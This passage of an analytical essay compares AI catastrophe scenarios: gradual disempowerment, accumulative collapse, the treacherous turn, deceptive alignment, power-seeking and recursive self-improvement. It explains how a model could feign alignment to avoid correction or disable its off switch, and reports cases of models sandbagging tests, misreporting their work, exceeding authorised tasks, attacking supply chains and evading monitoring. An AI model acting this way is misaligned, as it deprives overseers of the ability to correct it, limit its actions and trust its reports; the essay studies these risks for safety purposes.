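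For the loss to be permanent, people must also have no realistic way back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on AI does not prove this. Modern societies depend completely on electricity, for example, but voters can still change how their governments regulate it. Even a society that has lost nearly all its influence might regain it, as countries sometimes do after a dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would block the usual ways back, because strikes and revolts would have little force against a government and economy that no longer needed people. They give no probability or date for this.

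The process could begin well before AI replaces workers entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team may win business by being more efficient, even if its work reflects its members' values less faithfully. For example, a newspaper could lose readers to a rival whose editors approve AI-written articles that they would never have chosen to write. The editors would still approve every article, but their own judgement would have less and less influence on what was published.

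### Slow damage with a trigger

The accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes also starts slowly but ends in a sudden collapse. In this scenario, many AI systems cause separate problems in the economy, politics and security, and these problems make one another worse.

Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and constant surveillance has discouraged dissent. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals have learned to attack power grids through networks of household devices. None of this has destroyed civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people distrust one another too much to organise repairs. Governments dealing with crises at home cannot help one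 another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The cyberattack would be a disaster in any year, but Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society might have recovered from it. She therefore proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do to find risks that build up across many banks. Her story shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is, since every problem in it has to become severe and stay unsolved at the same time.

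*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a 2025 post by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a shorter crisis. In his story, developers can control AI well enough to make it extremely valuable, but they don't know how to control a superintelligence. Getting from that AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, and at least three companies are within six months of one another in AI development. War, terrorism, a coup by a company or government, and an AI that escapes control all become serious possibilities at about the same time.

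Nobody in the story has to behave unreasonably. Each company keeps going because its rivals do, and each government fears what another might do with a lead. AI systems regularly cause accidents and sometimes try to disable their safeguards, but people keep using them because they are so useful. Eventually one of the dangers becomes an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and he thinks AI development could also go very well.

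He considered it extremely unlikely that a leading company would voluntarily pause at this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused voluntarily in 2026, though only for weeks and before AI had reached the level he had in mind. The pauses weaken his assumption slightly, but they don't show that companies would hold back for years.

### Comparison with Max H's scenario

These stories differ from Max H's, and from one another, in how long they last and what has to go wrong.

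| Scenario | Duration | Systems involved | Does anything malfunction? | Could somebody stop it? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max H's runaway program | Hours to weeks once it starts to do serious harm | One program, perhaps with many copies | Yes, through a bug or behaviour nobody foresaw | Yes, at first, by pressing Ctrl+C | Unspecified, but probably many lives |
| *What failure looks like*, first part | Years or longer | Very many | No, the systems raise the scores people gave them | Not at any single moment | The ability to steer society |
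| *What failure looks like*, second part | Years of build-up, then a rapid breakdown | Very many | Yes, many systems fail together | During the build-up, if people can identify the influence-seekers | Control over society, and probably many lives |
| Gradual disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues | Probably years to decades | Most of the economy and government | No | Not at any single moment, and less easily over time | Influence first, and perhaps the means to survive |
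| Accumulative catastrophe, in Kasirzadeh | Years of damage, then a rapid collapse | Many, with separate faults | Yes, repeatedly | Before the trigger, by repairing the damage | Civilisation's ability to recover |
| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | Six months to three years | Several companies, governments and their AI systems | Perhaps not, since people could start a war | At many moments, but everyone has reasons to continue | Depends on which danger comes first |

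An improved off switch would help in Max H's case because there is a program to switch off. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, where any one company could switch off its AI but would lose its customers to a competitor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reaches a similar conclusion. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and suggests that much of the prevention would come from how society introduces AI and supports the people AI displaces.

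Gradual disempowerment also has less direct precedent than a fast failure. Programs have run out of control many times, as with worms and faulty updates, but no society has ever stopped needing human labour, so the case for gradual disempowerment has to rely on partial comparisons such as oil states. But it doesn't require a program to overcome determined resistance in a few days, the step for which Max H offers the least support.

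### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include only positive feedback, in which each problem makes the next one worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a problem provokes a response that reduces it. For instance, if automation puts many people out of work, they may vote to limit it.

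New technology has provoked organised resistance before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and some opponents of AI have tried to sabotage training data. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it. He expects events to unfold differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

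People's expectations about AI can matter as much as what it does. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the belief that superintelligence is near could likewise cause an upheaval before anyone builds it. This "social singularity", as he calls it, could stop AI development, but could also end in a crackdown that strengthens the people already in charge.

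His criticism is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for negative feedback that contains a problem until the problem crosses a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, but expect those who hold back to lose to competitors and AI policing to suppress revolts. Christiano expects popular movements for reform. The disagreement is over whether resistance would be strong enough.

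Jedlička's historical examples give his argument only limited support. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and the writers had more bargaining power because the studios needed them. A strike is much less effective when a company can replace the strikers with software, so resistance would work best early, before most people had suffered enough to join it. Still, Jedlička is right that a forecast should include this struggle, because people could win it while institutions still need their work. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupted them.

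### Whether an AI would wait, and whether losing control is bad

A different objection is that a capable AI would have no reason to take over slowly. It could think and act much faster than governments, and if people visibly lost power over many years, they would have time to react. The AI would do better to pretend to cooperate and then strike suddenly.

This is a good objection to the idea that a hostile AI would plan gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that an AI has a plan. In their account, human influence declines because companies and governments keep making choices that benefit them at the time. A sudden takeover could still come first. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the slow decline as what happens if developers succeed in making AI follow its users' wishes and "nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". A fast failure that ended humanity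 would make the slow one irrelevant, and Max H thinks the same is true of the dangers of superintelligence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether giving decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so AI that shared their goals might govern better and give them more of what they want. It also asks why society couldn't deal with problems as they appeared.

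Whether trustworthy AI would prevent a gradual loss of human influence depends partly on whose goals it serves. A company's AI can follow the company's wishes perfectly and still help it replace its workers or weaken a law that protects the public. Trustworthy AI advisers might warn everyone where this was leading. The warning would help a great deal if people could then agree to stop, but less if each company expected its rivals to continue. People would also be losing the influence they need to deal with problems as they appear.

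### How slow erosion could make a fast failure worse

A society that had given much of its work to AI might also be less able to stop a runaway program. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human skills once they think AI will soon take over a job. For example, a power company might train fewer engineers to run the grid by hand. The loss would go unnoticed until the automated system failed, when there might be too few engineers to take over.

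Small delays can matter a lot when a program copies itself. If the number of copies doubles every six hours and having fewer experts delays the response by one day, defenders face 16 times as many copies, provided there are enough vulnerable machines.

People must also recognise the danger and trust whoever tells them to disconnect something. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether a society whose judgement has already declined could see that its institutions were serving its interests less and less. Poor judgement would also matter in an emergency. If most people got their news and advice from AI systems, a fault in those systems could leave them unsure whether there was an emergency.

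However, replacing people doesn't always weaken a defence. Hugging Face caught its intruders quickly partly because AI sorted through its security alerts, and automatic trading halts act faster than any regulator could. The greater danger is that the defences and the runaway program might share a weakness, and that nobody might be left who could manage without either. Keeping some people trained and some equipment under manual control would protect against that, but it costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong.

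Fast failures could in turn speed up the gradual loss of human influence. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that visible emergencies absorb governments' attention while less visible losses of human influence continue. After a serious cyberattack, a government might well give AI more control over its networks because human defenders had been too slow. Even if that were a sensible response, it could leave fewer people able to step in next time.

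This slow erosion matters less for Max H's argument if a runaway program could cause a catastrophe within the next year or two, because it would have had little time to weaken the defences. It would matter more if the first failures were small and AI kept spreading for another decade, because by the time a later runaway program appeared, people would have much less practice at running things without AI.

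## Comparison with deception, power-seeking and self-improvement

Max H accepts that deception, power-seeking and recursive self-improvement are dangerous, but expects a runaway program to wreck the world before they matter. Whether that order is right depends on how each of the three dangers works and how capable an AI must be before each one begins.

### Deception and the treacherous turn

Most machines become safer as engineers improve them. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a future in which AI seems to follow this pattern for years. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the software's judgement, and smarter versions have fewer accidents. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in isolation. Its behaviour improves as it gets smarter, so they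 release it, and it turns against them.

A weak AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers does best to cooperate, because they can still switch it off. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn. A long record of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an AI is trustworthy, since a treacherous one would have the same record. The turn can also happen without a long-standing plan. An AI told to make its sponsor happy might do useful work for years, then implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain once it is able to.

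Bostrom's story doesn't explain how training could produce such a system. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) proposed a mechanism in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A trained model may itself search for actions that serve some objective, and that objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. If the model can predict that a bad score will lead to changes in its objective, it can protect that objective by scoring well, whatever the objective is, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

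In one example, a robot moves around a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the developers correct the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it pretends to have the right objective by going to A on the first two runs, they leave it unchanged, and it can go to B on the other three.

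Deceptive alignment requires three things of a model:

1. Its objective extends beyond the next training update.
2. It knows that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because it can escape.

A model that doesn't meet the first condition would go straight to B, and its developers would notice. Ordinary testing can therefore catch a bad objective in a short-sighted model but miss the same objective in one that plans ahead. Once a model cooperates fully, further training may do little to change its objective, because the objective no longer affects what it does. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure when training would produce objectives that last across updates.

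In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra describes a more ordinary route to deception. A company trains a model on many kinds of tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. Raters make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes gets a higher rating than an honest one. A model that can predict its raters' judgments well can learn to answer honestly when they can check and misleadingly when they can't. Pursuing high ratings is enough to produce this behavior, without any secret plan.

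Cotra argues that this would more likely than not end in an AI takeover if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to build them, and companies take only the obvious precautions. She chose the first and third assumptions to show what would happen without special efforts, and doesn't claim that they are true.

### Why many goals lead to power

Suppose a program has a 90% chance of finishing its task and will fail only if somebody switches it off. If it can disable the switch without hindering the task, its chance rises to 100%. The same calculation applies whether the task is to cure a disease or to sell paperclips. Money, computing power and extra passwords also help with most tasks, so acquiring them could be useful to programs with very different goals. A program will disable its switch or acquire these resources for such reasons only if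 it evaluates those actions and its objective doesn't penalize them.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, turned this idea into an argument with six premises. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost.
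2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

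Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022, and called his estimate "highly-unstable".

He contrasts this danger with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. Those can do terrible damage, but a power-seeking system would also try to defeat the people cleaning up after it. Max H's runaway program starts out more like a crash or a meltdown, "dangerous in the ordinary way" that faulty software can be.

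Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, on recursive self-improvement or on one AI dominating the world. So power-seeking could start in a gradual takeoff as well as a hard one, as soon as systems can plan well enough to identify how power would help achieve their goals.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In 2008 he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which becomes critical when each split atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Once AI passed the equivalent point, he expected it to reach superintelligence in weeks or less.

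Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may have to wait for computers, data or people. Progress could then slow down even if machines did all the research. They distinguish automating research from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. Only the second would fit Yudkowsky's forecast, and even that might last only until another resource ran short.

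### What a hard takeoff needs all at once

A hard takeoff that ends in catastrophe needs more than self-improvement. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out a chain of six conditions, where "quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks it.
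3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can do catastrophic harm.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

The second condition only distinguishes between cases, and Luuk treats the fifth as following almost automatically from the first four. So most of the disagreement is about whether anyone will build such an agent, how fast it could gain knowledge and control, and what it would do with them.

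Luuk doubts the third condition when the agent needs new physical technology, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. A simple model illustrates this. A fraction *r* of the available ideas are worth testing. A researcher of skill *β* picks the best idea with probability *β*, and otherwise picks one at random:

chance that a test is productive = *β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If 1% of ideas are worth testing, a researcher with a skill of 0.9 succeeds in 90.1% of tests and one with a skill of 0.1 succeeds in 10.9%. The better researcher is therefore about eight times as fast. On harder problems, this ratio can approach nine but never exceed it. Each test takes the same amount of time for both researchers. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher took about 95 times as long when each test lasted 100 times as long.

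The ceiling comes from how the model defines intelligence, because both researchers choose from the same ideas and run the same tests. A real superintelligence might think of ideas that no human would, or find a cheaper test. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration and concedes that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, such as hacking, where a test can take seconds.

The chain is one way to reach a catastrophe quickly, but Luuk notes that there are others, including an experiment that accidentally sets off a runaway process. Max H's scenario, which is of that kind, drops the first condition and replaces the deliberate misuse in the sixth with an accident. The operator may also give the program control that it would otherwise have to gain itself. Having fewer requirements makes an early catastrophe easier to imagine but not necessarily more probable, because a less intelligent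 program is also worse at acquiring knowledge or control that nobody gave it.

### The four dangers side by side

| | Runaway process | Deception | Power-seeking | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability needed** | Ordinary models joined to powerful tools | Understanding of how people train and test it | Planning, and knowledge of what power would do | Enough skill at AI research for each gain to bring another at least as large |
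| **Goals needed** | Only the task the operator set | High ratings, or a hidden objective that outlasts training | Almost any goal that more resources would help with | None of its own, since developers may want it |
| **Warning expected** | Smaller accidents | Clumsy lies at first, then possibly none | Small grabs for access while the system is weak | Faster research, visible mainly inside AI companies |
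| **What testing could reveal** | Faults in the complete system, if the test resembles real use | Lies by models that don't recognise the test | Attempts to gain access the task doesn't need | How much each new model speeds up research |
| **What could stop it** | Isolation, limited access, an off switch, backups | Better training, and ways to inspect a model's objectives | Limited access and early shutdown, and an objective that doesn't reward power | Harder problems, a shortage of computing power, or a pause |

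Self-improvement speeds up AI research, which doesn't hurt anybody directly but leaves less time to deal with the other three dangers. Deception also makes other dangers harder to deal with, because it makes the results of safety tests less reliable. A deceptive system that never gained much power could still do harm, but probably not on the scale that Bostrom or Carlsmith had in mind.

### Deception during the gradual rise

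AI models that are not superintelligent can already deceive. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for "covert actions", such as withholding important information or lying about what they had done. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately got some chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score could stop OpenAI from deploying it. Special training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

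Some of that improvement may have been misleading. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Training may therefore have made the models more honest, better at recognising tests, or both.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, was also less honest than its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

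The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. This resembles the problem in the theory of power-seeking, because a limit is often an obstacle to finishing the task. Training a model to get past obstacles can teach it to get past limits too.

Tests by the UK's AISI support the same conclusion. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI put the earlier GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. The model carried out an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. It sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some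 runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead anyway, in some cases because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it knew the exercise was a simulation. In the 2025 study, models that suspected they were being tested behaved better, but a model that believes its victims are imaginary might behave worse. Test results could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use.

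This evidence only partly fits the three conditions for deceptive alignment. Models that recognise tests partly meet the second condition, since they know that people are judging them. The results don't show an objective that lasts beyond the current task, or a plan to wait until training ends. GPT-6.1 Astra misled people about its work, but employees who hide a mistake do the same, usually without any plan to seize power. The July agents that hid how they had obtained their answers were mostly trying to get past an automatic scorer.

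Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use training that rewards correct behaviour. Cotra warned about a related response to a more serious failure. She thinks that if a company punishes a model it catches trying to seize control, the model may become more patient rather than more trustworthy, and researchers may see fewer warning signs. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests, as we would expect from her argument, but a more capable model would probably be better at this anyway.

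### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

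None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the effect of AI at 1.4 to 2 times. A METR trial published in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

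Anthropic's September 2026 system card for one of its new models reported no sustained doubling of the company's research speed. The METR investigators gave a higher estimate, roughly a twofold speed-up. The two figures may measure different things, but both suggest a speed-up far smaller than Yudkowsky's forecast would require.

Research can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that point by following a gain in capability around the loop:

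1. A model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. The better model raises research productivity by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
3. The extra research makes training more efficient by about the same percentage. This is because training efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year.
4. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model.

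The loop returns a full point only if one point of capability raises research productivity by about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff believed productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, which would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower.

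At 9%, each one-point gain eventually produces nearly 0.6 of a point more, which in turn produces about a third of a point, and so on, until the original gain has grown to about 2.4 points. The loop speeds up progress, but each round adds less than the one before, so it fades out. At 15% or more, it would continue unless something else stopped it.

The average could also hide a recent change. If the last eight of those 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain in productivity, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, two panels estimated the chance that by 2029 the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, would be growing three times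 as fast. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among skilled forecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor unaided.

Either a shortage of computing power or political opposition could prevent an acceleration, even if AI became an excellent researcher. Cunningham and colleagues report that local protests stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

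They also think an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow skills that a computer can check than with broader ones such as judgement. Those narrow skills include hacking, so self-improvement could make Max H's scenario more likely well before it produced a superintelligence.

### Rival predictions or stages of one process

The runaway program and the deceptive superintelligence are rival predictions of what ends the world, because only one of them can do it, but they overlap as descriptions of how AI goes wrong. Weaker forms of deception, power-seeking and self-improvement have appeared as AI has gradually improved, in the same models that people use to build agents. Cotra's story uses a sudden takeoff for simplicity, but she expects slower progress and thinks that her argument would still broadly apply.

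One kind of training could produce both dangers in turn. Developers reward a model for finishing tasks, so it becomes persistent. A persistent model with little foresight breaks limits and leaves plenty of evidence, much like Max H's program. A model with more foresight learns that people stop models that leave evidence. The underlying fault may be the same in both cases, but people may miss it in the second.

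Self-improvement would change how long the first stage lasts. Suppose AI spends two years at a level where runaway programs are dangerous but superintelligence doesn't exist, and each month has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 21%. If faster AI research shortens this period to six months, the risk falls to about 6%, unless the faster pace makes each month more dangerous. At 4% a month, the total would be about 22%. A strong feedback loop could therefore make Max H's order of events less likely by bringing superintelligence sooner.

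Other runaway failures, such as a worm or a faulty update, can do great damage without being an early sign of a deceptive system, and fixing them teaches little about deception. Max H is right to treat these as a separate danger. It is much less clear whether runaway failure comes before deception and power-seeking in capable agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, since they showed some concealment and power-seeking while still running out of control in the ordinary way.

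### Whether the first danger matters most

A commenter on Max H's post compared the situation to a man who shoots himself while jumping off a cliff into the sea: "Gotta dodge the bullet before you worry about the landing." This is good advice about which danger to address first, but it doesn't show that the earlier danger is greater.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an early catastrophe ends humanity, and a 30% chance that a later one does if the world survives the first. These numbers are only an illustration. The total risk is:

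5% + (95% × 30%) = 33.5%

Halving the early risk lowers the total by 1.75 percentage points, to 31.75%, while halving the later risk lowers it by 14.25 points, to 19.25%. With other numbers, halving the early risk can lower the total more.

| Early risk | Later risk, if the world survives | Total risk | Reduction from halving the early risk | Reduction from halving the later risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
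| 5% | 30% | 33.5% | 1.75 points | 14.25 points |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 30% | 5% | 33.5% | 14.25 points | 1.75 points |

Halving the larger risk helps more than halving the smaller one, regardless of which comes first. The early danger deserves most of the effort if Max H's stronger claim is right and an early catastrophe is likely, but it may deserve much less if such a catastrophe is merely possible, as in the weaker claim.

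The cost of reducing each risk matters too. In the first row, halving the early risk achieves about as much as lowering the later one from 30% to 28.2%. Isolating test systems and keeping backups are well understood, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If a given budget could halve the early risk but barely change the later one, it would be better spent on the early risk, even though that risk is smaller.

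The calculation also assumes that the early catastrophe is final. If only one in ten such disasters ended humanity and the survivors of the others went back to building AI, the early risk of extinction would be 0.5%, and halving it would cut the total by less than 0.2 points. Preventing a disaster that killed millions would still be worthwhile for its own sake. People disagree sharply about whether the world could recover from AI failures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, and found that their views on existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and whether people could recover from its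 failures.

The two risks may not be independent, because small early failures can teach people how to prevent larger ones. If a policy halved the early risk but hid enough warning signs to raise the later risk from 30% to 32%, the total would rise slightly, to 33.7%. A policy that halved the early risk and also cut the later risk to 27% would reduce the total by 4.7 points, more than twice as much as halving the early risk alone.

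Timing is another reason not to deal with the dangers strictly in order. If research on deception takes ten years and superintelligence is five years away, it would be too late to start that research after the early danger has passed.

### Which safety work helps with both

Limits on what AI systems can reach help whether a system is faulty or hostile, even if nobody knows which it is. Luuk recommends giving each system only the access it needs, isolating important equipment, and requiring separate approval for sensitive actions. In Luuk's digital simulations, approval delays cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the delays took up a much larger share of the faster agent's time.

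The simulated agents could not get round the approvals, though. If a superintelligence could get past any safeguard, including limits on access, alignment would be the only protection left. Luuk agrees with this, but doubts that every system has a flaw it could exploit. Access limits are therefore more dependable against Max H's program than against the systems Bostrom describes.

Backups, timely software updates and staff who can run equipment by hand mostly help with the early danger. They let people recover from damage, but recovery is little use if a hostile system stays in control and can repeat the damage.

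Deceptive alignment needs different research. Developers can't tell what a model is pursuing from its good behaviour alone, so they would have to examine its internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues suggested selecting models partly through such examination, but in 2019 they considered it out of reach. They also warned that the inspector might have to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them. A crude tree search that deletes the wrong files has no hidden objective to find, so this work would do little to prevent that kind of accident.

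Training against visible bad behaviour makes today's agents less likely to cause accidents, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do it. If Cotra is right, it can also teach more capable models which kinds of bad behaviour people notice, and so may increase the risk of deception. A developer can check for this by keeping some tests out of training and seeing whether the model improves on those too, though the check works only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests.
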